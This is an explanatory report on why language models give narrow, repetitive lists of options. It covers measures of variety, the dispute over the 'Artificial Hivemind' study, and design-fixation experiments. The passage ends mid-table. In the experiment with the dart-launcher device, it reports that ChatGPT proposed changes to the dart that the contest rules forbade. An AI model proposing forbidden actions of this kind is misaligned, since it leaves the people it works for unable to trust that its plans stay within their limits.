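# Why language models fixate on familiar options, and how to get a wider set for a decision

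## What an option set is, and how a model comes to write one

Many people now use large language models, computer programs that generate text, to list possible actions, such as policies for a city, products for a firm, or ways to respond to a threat. The lists tend to repeat the same familiar answers within one conversation, across new conversations, and often across models from different companies. The repetition is easy to miss because a list of ten options can contain only three ideas, worded differently.

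Heat waves give an example. The European heat wave of 2003 caused over 40,000 deaths, according to *Modular Deep-Learning-Based Early Warning System for Deadly Heatwave Prediction* (2025). Suppose that a city official asks a model for ten ways to cut such deaths and receives the following list, invented here for illustration:

1. Open cooling centres in libraries.
2. Keep public swimming pools open longer in the afternoon.
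3. Park air-conditioned buses in busy squares.
4. Put misting stations in parks.
5. Send heat alerts by text message.
6. Run a radio campaign about drinking enough water.
7. Hand out leaflets on the signs of heat stroke.
8. Plant street trees.
9. Coat roofs with reflective paint.
10. Replace dark paving with pale stone.

Items 1 to 4 give people somewhere cool to go, items 5 to 7 tell them about the danger, and items 8 to 10 make the city itself cooler over the years. Nothing on the list helps a person lying in a hot bedroom at night, and that gap may matter a good deal. The 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest killed people in an area where homes often lack air conditioning. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a test suite for weather forecasts, points out that heat becomes more dangerous when the nights stay hot. Grants for bedroom air conditioners or evening calls on people who live alone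 are ordinary proposals, but the official never sees them. Real answers can be narrow in the same way. In a sample reply in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a model asked for the single best action on the climate crisis offered renewable energy, efficiency and carbon pricing.

### Options, option sets and option spaces

An option is a course of action that the person deciding could choose. The option set is the list of options that person actually has in front of them. This list limits all the later work. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) argues that later development can improve the candidates on a list but cannot restore variety that was missing from the start.

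The option space is everything that could have been on the list. Nobody can write it out in full, so the usual course is to describe it by a few dimensions and the values each can take. For the heat-wave problem, three dimensions might do:

- what the measure supplies: cooler surroundings, information, personal contact, a rule, or money;
- who carries it out: the city government, employers, landlords, health workers, or neighbours;
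- when they carry it out: years ahead, by day during the heat, or by night during the heat.

These make 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 combinations. The official's ten items fall into three of them, all with the city government as the actor. Breadth is how much of the option space an option set covers, regardless of how many items it has or how varied their wording is. Twenty more kinds of cooling centre would triple the length of the list without adding breadth. A list of four could be broader than the list of ten if it consisted of text alerts from the city, a rule under which employers stop outdoor work in the afternoon, shutters that landlords fit years ahead, and night-time visits from neighbours to people living alone.

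Deng and colleagues built a grid of this kind to compare ideas for fitness products from people and from models. It has nine industry contexts, nine psychological needs and ten product forms, which make 810 combinations. A portable dumbbell set for holidays falls under strength, convenience and traditional equipment. Two descriptions of that set belong in the same cell even if their wording differs.

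A count like this is not a target, since some of the 75 combinations make little sense and someone who divided up the problem differently would get another total. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity means something only in relation to a context, and that the people concerned have to say which differences matter to them. Choosing the dimensions by looking at the list itself can leave out those on which all the items are the same. An official who sorted the ten items into groups, for example, would probably never think of "who carries it out" as a dimension, because the answer is the same for every item.

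Breadth is also useful in only some parts of an answer. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should agree on drug interactions and dangerous doses, but the treatments suggested, from medicines to therapy, should vary. Likewise, the official wants varied measures but one correct account of what heat does to the body.

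### Prediction, training and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Pre-training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Verma (2026) gives an example in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training. A base model asked for the capital of France may reply with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

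Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages:

- **Example answers.** In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to instructions. This is where it picks up the habit of meeting a request for ten measures with a numbered list.
- **Preference training.** People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains, a second model learns to predict the human rankings, and its scores then steer the language model. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, works straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
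- **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt (does the answer to the sum match, does the code pass its tests), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The Allen Institute for AI published a complete example, including the training data and the intermediate versions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took one base model through all three stages twice, once to make a model that answers directly and once to make a "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The largest developers may repeat the stages, as Verma notes. A list of heat-wave measures can't be checked against an answer key, so human examples and preferences probably shape it more directly than checkable rewards do, although Ettinger and colleagues also extended reinforcement learning to general chat. The stage that reduces variety the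 most differs even between models trained with the same sequence of stages, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

After training, the internal numbers stay fixed. For a given text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting in that formula. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

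pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works this through for a customer-service model with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. This report adds the last column below, which gives the chance that two separate sessions make the same choice, calculated by summing the squares of the paper's probabilities.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for clarification | Deny request | Two sessions agree |
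|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 32% |

If four steps were equally likely, two sessions would choose the same one 25% of the time. A higher temperature therefore makes sessions agree less often, but it never changes the order of the candidates, so the favourite at 0.5 is still the favourite at 2. Temperature also acts on tokens rather than ideas, so a less likely word may just start another sentence about cooling centres. Deng and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not close the gap in variety between their model and people. Some users can no longer adjust it, because Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

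### Why each item depends on the ones before it

Once the software has drawn a token, it adds that token to the text, and the model computes its next scores from the longer text. By the time the model reaches item 2 of a list, the text includes "cooling centres in libraries", which makes other public places with cool air more likely to appear than they would have been without it. Deng and colleagues describe the same pattern in ideas for fitness products, where an early smart device with progress tracking may lead to more ideas that combine sensors with feedback.

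Rios-Sialer describes a model as a tree of possible texts, in which each opening leads to its own branch. In one experiment, the prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, for a love story about a nurse. Without a supplied opening, the model mostly wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. An opening that made the nurse a woman, as the model did by default, hardly changed the stories, but a few opening words that made the nurse a man shifted the whole distribution of endings toward more same-sex couples.

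Asking for "ten more" in the same conversation is therefore not a fresh start, because the first ten items remain in the text. A new session, meaning a separate conversation, contains nothing from the old one. In thinking models, the visible list follows a stretch of reasoning in which the model may already have settled on a direction, so item 1 may not be the first idea it wrote down. On some models the user cannot turn thinking off; Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the loss of that option among the changes in that model.

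### Three kinds of sameness

The official met *repetition within a session*, in which later items resemble earlier ones. Psychologists call it fixation when a person looking for new solutions keeps to a familiar one or to an example they have just seen. Deng and colleagues apply the word to models too. Fixation covers only this kind of sameness, which experiments have produced in both people and models.

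*Sameness across sessions of one model* appears when a hundred cities send the same request in a hundred fresh sessions and most of the lists open with cooling centres. The sessions all start from the same point, whereas a hundred people would differ more because each knows a different small part of the world. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows the seasonal migration of birds, an idea that a sedentary software engineer would be unlikely to have. Deng and colleagues call this spread of knowledge "knowledge partitioning" and find that models lack it, and that the recent gpt-5.6-sol lacks it even more than the older GPT-4o.

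*Sameness across different models* means that asking a second company's model may not reveal options the first one missed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models from three companies for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, though 36 rarer comparisons also appeared.

The published terms are easy to misread. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which Schaeffer and colleagues dispute, uses "intra-model repetition" to mean that one model gives similar answers to repeated requests in separate sessions, not that it repeats itself within a list. The paper calls similarity between models "inter-model homogeneity".

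"Mode collapse" is used even more loosely. In statistics, the mode is the most common value, and the phrase was first applied to an earlier family of image generators that produced only some of the kinds of picture in their training data. Rios-Sialer observes that writers on language models now apply it to a wide range of losses. For option sets, the term is useful in a narrower sense, where a model's answers concentrate on its most likely few more than the range of good answers warrants. The range of good answers matters because some questions have only one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise defines the term against a target, as outputs more alike on average than the target's, and reports that models can also be too varied. Mode collapse in this sense describes sameness across sessions. It can contribute to repetition within a list, and two models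 that collapse onto the same answer will look alike, but collapse alone does not make one model resemble another.

These kinds of sameness can occur separately. A model might give each of the hundred cities the same ten very different measures. Each city would then have a wide choice, but the country as a whole would try only ten measures. Dhingra reports that current models tend to gather several views into one response, which leaves less variation between responses. The reverse also occurs. When Deng and colleagues told each session to answer as a different ordinary person, the sessions started further apart, but each one then explored less. An official who asks once, for one city, needs a wide list, however many other cities receive the same one. A national agency that collects proposals from every city also has to watch for shared starting points.

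It makes sense to start by measuring how varied a model's list is, because length and fresh wording can both make a list seem broader than it is. The next step is to learn what models tend to omit, since a measurement on badly chosen dimensions will miss the gaps in the list. The third is to judge whether the missing options could change the decision, because every extra option takes time to assess. A city that only has to choose a building for its next cooling centre, for example, doesn't need options about landlord rules. If the missing options do matter, the last step is to widen the list with a remedy that fits the kind of sameness found in the first step.

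## Measuring how varied the options are

Reducing the official's ten heat-wave measures to three ideas requires judging which measures are the same. Some researchers judge this by comparing texts with a formula, some count only identical words as a match, and others have people or a language model sort the answers into groups. Much of the disagreement over how similar models' answers are comes from this choice of method.

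### Similarity between texts

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training shapes the network so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which several research teams use for this purpose, produces 1,536 numbers per text. The list works like an arrow in a space of 1,536 dimensions, and the usual score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows u and v:

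cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing to do with each other. For n answers, the mean pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs:

S = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ).

A high S means little variety. The method is attractive for large studies because a computer can score millions of answers without anyone defining categories first.

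The score reflects wording as well as content. Among the fitness ideas that Deng and colleagues collected, two nearly identical ideas from human participants had a similarity of only 0.37, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. Someone using this score to remove duplicates would keep both versions of the first idea and might delete one of the two different products. The error also skews comparisons between people and models. When the team repeated its analysis with embeddings, people's ideas were still more varied than the model's, but one measure made the gap two to three times as large as the category counts did. A likely reason is that sessions of one model share a writing style, while a hundred strangers write in different styles.

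An average similarity score also doesn't show whether a pool of answers contains any alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a mean similarity of 0.8 can come from a pool in which most answers repeat one idea and a minority offer something else, or from a pool in which every answer mildly rephrases the rest.

### The effective number of ideas

Once somebody has sorted the answers into groups, the shares of the groups can go into a formula. If pᵢ is the share of group i, the Shannon entropy is −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number is its exponential:

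N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective number, N, is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy. If three ideas each get a third of the answers, N is 3. If one idea gets 80% of the answers and two others get 10% each, the entropy is 0.639 and N is about 1.9, slightly less variety than two equally common ideas. The official's list, with groups of four, three and three items, has an N of 2.97.

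Two equally common ideas give an N of 2.0, and three ideas with shares of 80, 10 and 10% give almost the same value. A new session is equally likely to start from either idea in the first case, while in the second it starts from the most common one four times in five, though someone who keeps asking can find a third idea. It therefore helps to report the share of the most common idea alongside N. Shares matter less within a single list than across many sessions. Someone who reads a whole list sees an idea that occurs once as surely as one that occurs six times, so the plain count of ideas is usually the better measure for one list.

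Sample size affects both figures, because rare ideas turn up only in large samples. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the species in two forests, and they correct for it with *coverage*, the probability that the next observation belongs to a kind already seen. The simplest estimate is

C ≈ 1 − f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose that twenty sessions yield 200 measures against heat deaths and that ten ideas among them occur only once. Coverage is then about 95%, and roughly one further item in twenty would be a new idea. Items in one session depend on each other, so the figure is rough. It also refers only to what the model tends to produce. A model that never mentions landlords can reach 99% coverage without mentioning them.

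Comparing two sources fairly requires trimming their samples to equal coverage rather than equal size. With equal sizes, the more varied source would lose more of its rare ideas, so the difference in variety would look smaller than it is.

### Counting categories and combinations

The 28 categories in Deng and colleagues' fitness-product grid form 810 combinations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first labelled each idea in detail and merged the labels into 21 categories. The researchers then split categories that combined distinct concepts and removed overlaps, which produced the final 28. GPT-4o assigned each idea to one category on each dimension, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from another company, repeated the sorting as a check.

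The team calculates three scores from the labels: how many of the 28 categories a set of ideas covers, how many of the 810 combinations it covers, and on how many of the three dimensions two ideas differ on average. For example, suppose a set contains a coaching subscription for runners and smart equipment for strength training, both meant to show the user's progress. The two ideas address the same psychological need but differ in context and form, so the set covers five categories and two combinations, and the ideas differ on two dimensions.

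The same arithmetic works for heat waves, where the grid from the previous section has 13 categories and 75 combinations. The table compares the official's list of ten with that section's broader list of four, which ranged from the city's text alerts to neighbours' night-time visits.

| Measure | List of ten | List of four | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories touched | 5 | 11 | 13 |
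| Combinations touched | 3 | 4 | one per item |
| Dimensions on which two items differ, on average | 0.93 | 2.83 | 3 |
| New categories per further item | 0.27 | 2.70 | 3 |

The last row is the slope of a straight line fitted to the running total of categories. Deng and colleagues use it to measure fixation within a session. A flat line means that later ideas fall into categories the early ones already covered. To measure the shared starting point, they look only at the first idea from each session, which no earlier idea could have influenced. A single score for the whole pool would mix these two problems, and the team's experiments, described in the next section, depend on separating them.

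Longer lists tend to contain more combinations, so a comparison needs lists of equal length or samples of equal coverage. A grid can also be too coarse. The heat-wave grid puts text alerts and leaflets in the same cell, although only leaflets reach people without phones. If such a difference could change the decision, the grid needs a separate dimension for it, in this case whom the measure reaches.

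### The "Artificial Hivemind" study

The best-known evidence that models answer alike comes from comparing embeddings of their answers. *Artificial Hivemind*, published in October 2025, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, selected from 26,000 that real users had sent to a chatbot. It reported results for 25 models in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request. Within a single model, the average similarity of the answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

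The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight different models on average. If the models' answers had been completely distinct, all 50 would have come from one model. Finally, the researchers tried min-p, a token-sampling rule its inventors had presented as a way to increase variety. With min-p, 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

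In one example from the study, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, their answers formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these results in September 2026, using new answers from fifteen models and responses from 43 of the original models, shared by the first team. The first result to fail was the division into two clusters. A flat plot shows only two directions of variation, which accounted for between 25% and 41% of the total in the new data. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found more than two groups.

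The team then had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to, without using embeddings. River appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, followed by sculptor (18.4%), pickpocket (16.4%), weaver (13.6%) and many rarer comparisons. (The shares total more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original models' responses, river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim because, of the twelve metaphor topics Schaeffer's team had fixed in advance, it produced the least variety within each model.

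A long tail is more useful than two tight clusters to someone who wants options. The alternatives already occur under the plain request, so changing the request may be enough to make them more common, and the team found that rewording raised the measured variety. The tail is thinner than it looks, though, because 26 of the 37 comparisons occurred only in answers that listed several metaphors. There were 132 such answers among the 750, mostly from five of the models. Among the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number fell from 6.23 to 1.86.

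The dispute over the 0.8 threshold matters more widely because it affects all 100 requests. Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what dissimilar answers would score. *Artificial Hivemind* compared its figures with pairs of answers to different requests, which typically score around 0.11. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a note on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. But two people answering the same question would also write on the same subject, in the same language and at a similar length, which raises the score even if their ideas differ.

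Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of texts that answer the same request with different ideas, for example a river metaphor and a metaphor of a thief stealing hours. To identify different ideas, they clustered the embeddings for 50 requests and had a model label the core idea of each text for 15 requests. The typical similarity was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with labeling.

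| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the original study, with min-p | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, identified by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, identified by labels | 54% | 20% |

So between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, the threshold that was supposed to show convergence. Pairs in the original study exceed it two to three times as often, so the models do repeat ideas, though less than they appeared to in the comparison with unrelated requests. The pattern persists in newer models. The fifteen models Schaeffer tested, many of them released in 2025 and 2026, had a mean within-model similarity of 0.805 on the metaphor task.

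Neither team knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a model that often makes the comparison may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers for three of the requests, but suspected that language models had written most of them and dropped the data. The finding about eight models also lacks a human baseline. If the 25 models were indistinguishable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight is therefore between complete separation and complete mixing, but nobody has measured where 25 independent human writers would fall.

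The researchers acknowledge part of this in the original paper's discussion of limitations, where they write that embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation and that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify. They posted a revised version on October 6, 2026, a week after the critique, but do not seem to have published a separate reply.

Some of the agreement also comes from the requests themselves. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) finds that models agree more than chance would predict on 93 of the same 100 requests. Some requests have few sensible answers, or wording that practically supplies the answer, while others have a wide range of answers beyond the first one. Agreement is a loss to the user only when that wider range exists. The paper's scoring puts time metaphors in this group, along with team advice and analogies for geopolitical events. This is compatible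 with Schaeffer's ranking of time as a narrow topic, because *CHOIR* compares time metaphors with a mixed set of requests, while Schaeffer compares them with metaphors on eleven other topics.

### A census with exact matches and human answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses one-word answers, which can be compared without embeddings or labels. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers, eight times each, and counted two answers as the same only if the words matched. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses.

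To rank individual models, Parikh calculates how surprising each one's answers are to somebody who knows only what the other 104 models say. If model m gives the answers a₁ to a_K, and q₋ₘ(a) is the share of answer a among all the other models, the surprisal in bits is

s(m) = −(1/K) × Σₖ log₂ q₋ₘ(aₖ).

A model whose answers each had a share of one half would score 1 bit, and each additional bit halves that share. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 1.19, a typical share of about 44%, and DeepSeek v3.2 scores 3.23, or about 11%. A high score can mean that a model repeats the same unusual answers or that its answers vary widely, so Parikh also scores each model's most frequent answers alone. Claude Fable 5 still scores high on that measure (it named gouda all eight times it was asked for a cheese), while some models tuned for role-play score much lower.

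When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the second most common one. Tesla makes up 95% of the inventors they name other than Edison, and Apple makes up 89% of the brands other than Nike. Because the second choice is nearly as predictable as the first, ruling out the obvious answer adds limited variety.

Unlike the Hivemind dispute, the census also has human answers collected before language models existed. Psychologists have long recorded which members of a category come to mind first, and 20 of Parikh's categories appear in norms from American undergraduates around 2004. The models' answers are more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20. On average, the top answer makes up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Oak makes up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the students'. Orange, which 14% of the students named as their first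 fruit, appears 3 times in 828 model answers. With one vote per model, on the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number is 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

Those figures are the clearest evidence that models' answers are less varied than people's, at least on a task this simple. The comparison is not a matched experiment, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh uses only the first, while each model gave one word. The result also depends on which people are asked. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, and the models' answers were more varied. Small changes of wording can also produce or remove a consensus. "Name a gemstone" splits the models between diamond (30%), sapphire, ruby and emerald, but with "a precious stone" diamond gets 88%. Naming a tree is also very different from planning for a heat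 wave, where an answer has many parts and a list can include more than the favourite.

### Models compared with web search

For longer answers, a baseline drawn from documents can replace one drawn from people. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 models with ordinary web search on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and the Berlin Wall. The researchers used 200 phrasings of the request to obtain 1.7 million responses, which they split into 70 million claims. They treated two claims as the same only if each implied the other. To check this, they used embeddings to find the six most similar candidates for each claim, then used a model trained to recognise implication to decide which ones matched. This keeps the speed of embeddings and avoids most of the confusion between wording and meaning.

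The measure is the effective number of claims, calculated at equal coverage. The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 per topic. Google results for just the topic's name, at most 40 pages, averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The researchers call this search a weak baseline because searching with several phrases would find more. Giving the models retrieved documents raised their variety considerably, but it remained below that of search. Large models were less varied than small ones.

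The result means a planner who spends an hour reading published sources may find claims that hundreds of prompts would miss. However, it covers statements about a topic, not proposals for action, and the search pages also have gaps. For five of eight countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one, and an English search might well have the same slant.

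Whether variety rises or falls over time depends on the measure. *What and Whose Knowledge?* finds that variety rises with newer releases in every model family except Qwen. Parikh finds that first choices move closer to the consensus from release to release in four of six families (GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen), while several recent Claude models move away from it. Deng and colleagues also found less varied first ideas in a newer GPT model. These findings can all be true, because a model may report more facts about heat deaths than its predecessor and still suggest cooling centres first more often.

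### Checking a list of one's own

No automatic score has passed a test against human judgement at the scale of these studies. Schaeffer and colleagues note that language models are questionable judges too, because they give higher ratings to text that resembles their own and their ratings change with the wording of the instructions. People can sort a few hundred options by hand without a score. The following procedure needs a spreadsheet and perhaps a day.

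1. **Fix the dimensions before reading the model's answers.** For heat deaths they could come from a list of who has legal powers or money, from the times and places of past deaths, and from the people who work with the groups at risk. Each dimension should have a value for "other". If many items end up there, the grid needs another value, and every item needs sorting again.

2. **Sample fresh sessions.** Ten to twenty new conversations are a reasonable start, with any memory of earlier chats switched off. Half can use one wording and half another, in case the consensus belongs to the phrase, as with the precious stones. The prompt should not mention the dimensions at this stage, since the aim is to see what the model offers unaided.

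3. **Sort the items and count.** Two people, or a person and a model from a different company, assign one value per dimension without seeing which session an item came from, then settle their disagreements. The counts of categories and combinations follow directly. If coverage is low, more sessions will probably add ideas. If it is high and the grid is still mostly empty, repeating the same request will not help much.

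4. **Look at first items and at growth separately.** If most sessions open with the same combination, the problem is a shared starting point, and the official needs sessions that begin elsewhere. If the first items differ but each list soon stops adding categories, the problem is fixation within the session.

5. **Compare with a baseline.** Colleagues can write down their own options before they see the model's. Deng and colleagues excluded participants who had spent more than a tenth of the session away from the survey page, which cut their sample from 121 to 99, and a workshop without laptops achieves the same thing more cheaply. Documents are the alternative: other cities' heat plans, inquiries into past heat waves, evaluations of schemes that failed. The baseline goes through the same sorting, and any combination that it contains and the model never produced goes on a list of gaps to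 examine. Some of those gaps will be impractical ideas that deserved to be missing. An empty list of gaps is weak reassurance if the colleagues and the documents share the model's habits, so at least one contributor should come from outside the usual circle, such as a district nurse or a tenant on a top floor.

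## Design-fixation experiments on people and on models

Psychologists studied fixation in people long before language models existed, and researchers who test models have borrowed the term and much of the method. Most experiments in both fields look only at narrowing within one person or one session. The study by Deng and colleagues, described below, also measures the shared starting point and finds that the two problems differ greatly in size.

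### Water jars and chess problems

Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration of fixation in 1942. He asked people to measure out a set amount of water using three jars of different sizes. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, for example, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly describe the usual procedure in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks*. People could solve the first five problems with the same sequence. It also worked for the next two, but those had a simpler solution as well. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, people could just fill the first jar and pour off 3. The vast majority still used the long sequence. The eighth problem had only the short solution. Many people called it insoluble, but a comparison group given only that problem solved it quickly.

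Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Bilalić and colleagues gave chess players a position with a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked them to find the quickest checkmate. Even experts missed the shorter one. They found it when the position was changed so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked.

A *mental set*, or the Einstellung effect, occurs when a method that has worked before keeps people from considering a better one. *Functional fixedness* is failing to see a new use for a familiar object. *Design fixation* is sticking to the features of an existing solution, and Neroni and colleagues consider it closer to mental set than to functional fixedness, despite the similar name. A city official planning for heat waves could show all three. Answering every problem by opening another building would be a mental set, and overlooking that a parked,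 air-conditioned school bus can serve as a cool room would be functional fixedness. Copying a neighbouring city's plan, including cooling centres that close at 5 p.m., would be design fixation.

### Copying a flawed example

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith extended the study of fixation from puzzles to design. They asked people to come up with ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind users and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. According to *Idea fixation in design*, most of the participants were senior mechanical engineering students, and one experiment used professional engineers. Half received only the written brief, while the other half also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults, some of which contradicted the brief. The researchers then counted how often features of the picture appeared in the participants' designs.

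Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but the group shown the picture produced designs that resembled it more. They also repeated its faulty features, even when the instructions told them to avoid particular ones. The copied faults make the experiment convincing, because someone who copies a good feature may simply have judged it to be good, which doesn't explain copying a feature that contradicts the brief. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* notes that the result held for four different design problems and for experienced designers.

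In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues repeated the experiment at a workshop in January 2008 and analysed the work of 31 people, mainly engineering academics. The task was to design a device for shelling peanuts without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa. Nine people got only the brief, and twelve also saw a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells without separating them from the nuts. The participants had the training to notice that such a machine would be expensive to make and would probably damage the peanuts. Even so, those who saw it had fewer ideas in 45 minutes than those who got only the brief, reused more of its features and proposed more petrol engines. They only partly noticed its influence.

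A third group of ten saw the same press along with help: a short description of what the device had to do, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation. They copied less than the group that saw the press alone, but several of the differences are statistically weak because the groups were so small.

Evidence is mixed on whether warning people about an example reduces fixation. Linsey and colleagues review earlier work in which one team asked people to avoid designs that resembled the examples and found no significant drop in similarity, while another team eliminated fixation with instructions that described the example's shortcomings. Explaining what is wrong with an example may work better than just asking people to be different, but Jansson and Smith's participants copied features that the instructions had specifically warned them about.

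People can also fixate without seeing anybody else's solution. Neroni and colleagues had engineers design a series of bridges as cheaply as possible in a computer game, and analysed the results from 36 of the engineers. In the first kind of trial, a bridge held only if it used every available anchor point. Later trials also allowed a cheaper bridge that left some points out. Participants who had developed a mental set failed to find the cheaper design. This experiment is closer to a model writing a list than the picture experiments are, because the designer's own earlier solutions narrow the search.

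### Early experiments with AI tools

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) adapted the flawed-example method to people working with AI. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as possible for a kind and intelligent chatbot. All saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked unaided, twenty could use Google's image search, and twenty could use the image generator Midjourney V4. Two raters who did not know the study's aims counted how many of the 14 features each sketch repeated.

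Both the image generator and image search increased copying compared with no aid. On the probit scale of the statistical model, the increase was 0.32 for the generator (89% interval 0.11 to 0.55) and 0.27 for search (0.05 to 0.49). For a typical sketch, that corresponds to about 3.3 copied features without an aid, 4.6 with search and 4.9 with the generator. The difference between the two aids is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the experiment doesn't show that generated images fixate people more than ordinary pictures do. The evidence that the generator led to fewer and less varied sketches is also weak, because the intervals for those effects include zero.

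The participants' prompts suggest one reason, which is that a person who has just seen the example may describe something like it to the generator and get back four polished versions. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also saw what they call "fixation displacement", in which people shift their attention from the example to the generated images and copy those instead. The experiment measures fixation in people who use a model, and the model's output is only part of the cause.

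In *ChatGPT as an inventor*, Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues (2024) gave a model the designer's role. Six teams had 48 hours in October 2023 to build a device that would shoot a foam dart as far as possible. Five teams were pairs of engineering students. ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4, made every decision for the sixth, and two people built what it described and reported the results back to it.

ChatGPT proposed five mechanisms and recommended compressed air. When the parts did not fit together, it switched to a spring. The spring launcher's range rose from 5 metres to 12 and then stopped improving, but ChatGPT kept suggesting refinements, including changes to the dart, which the rules forbade. It moved on to elastic bands only after the organisers had the team ask it to try another of its original ideas. The team went back to the spring and came second with 14.8 metres. The winners used compressed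 air, ChatGPT's first recommendation, and reached almost 38 metres.

Ege and colleagues call this design fixation, but one conversation is weak evidence for it. ChatGPT left its first mechanism too early and its second too late, and fixation explains only the second mistake. The researchers counted 8 of ChatGPT's 15 prototypes as refinements of an earlier design, a smaller share than in four of the five student teams. Sticking to one idea is also not always an error. Baigelenov, Shukla and Parsons (2025) recall in *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* that expert designers often do it. Near a deadline, a launcher that shoots straight is worth keeping.

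A smaller observation from the preparations is closer to the 1991 experiment. When a trial prompt listed the machines in the workshop, ChatGPT often fixated on the last one. It proposed 3D-printing every prototype if the list ended with a 3D printer, and laser-cutting them all if it ended with a laser cutter. The researchers replaced the list with the general word "makerspace". They don't report how often the fixation occurred, but anyone who adds a few examples to a request for options runs the same risk.

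### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

Deng and colleagues gave people and models the same task, which the earlier studies had not done. Ninety-nine people each entered ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate sessions. Both the people and the model could see the ideas they had already entered in their own session. The team then repeated the model sessions with two newer models, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores use the grid of 28 categories and 810 combinations described in the previous section.

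| Measure | People | GPT-4o | gpt-5.6-sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
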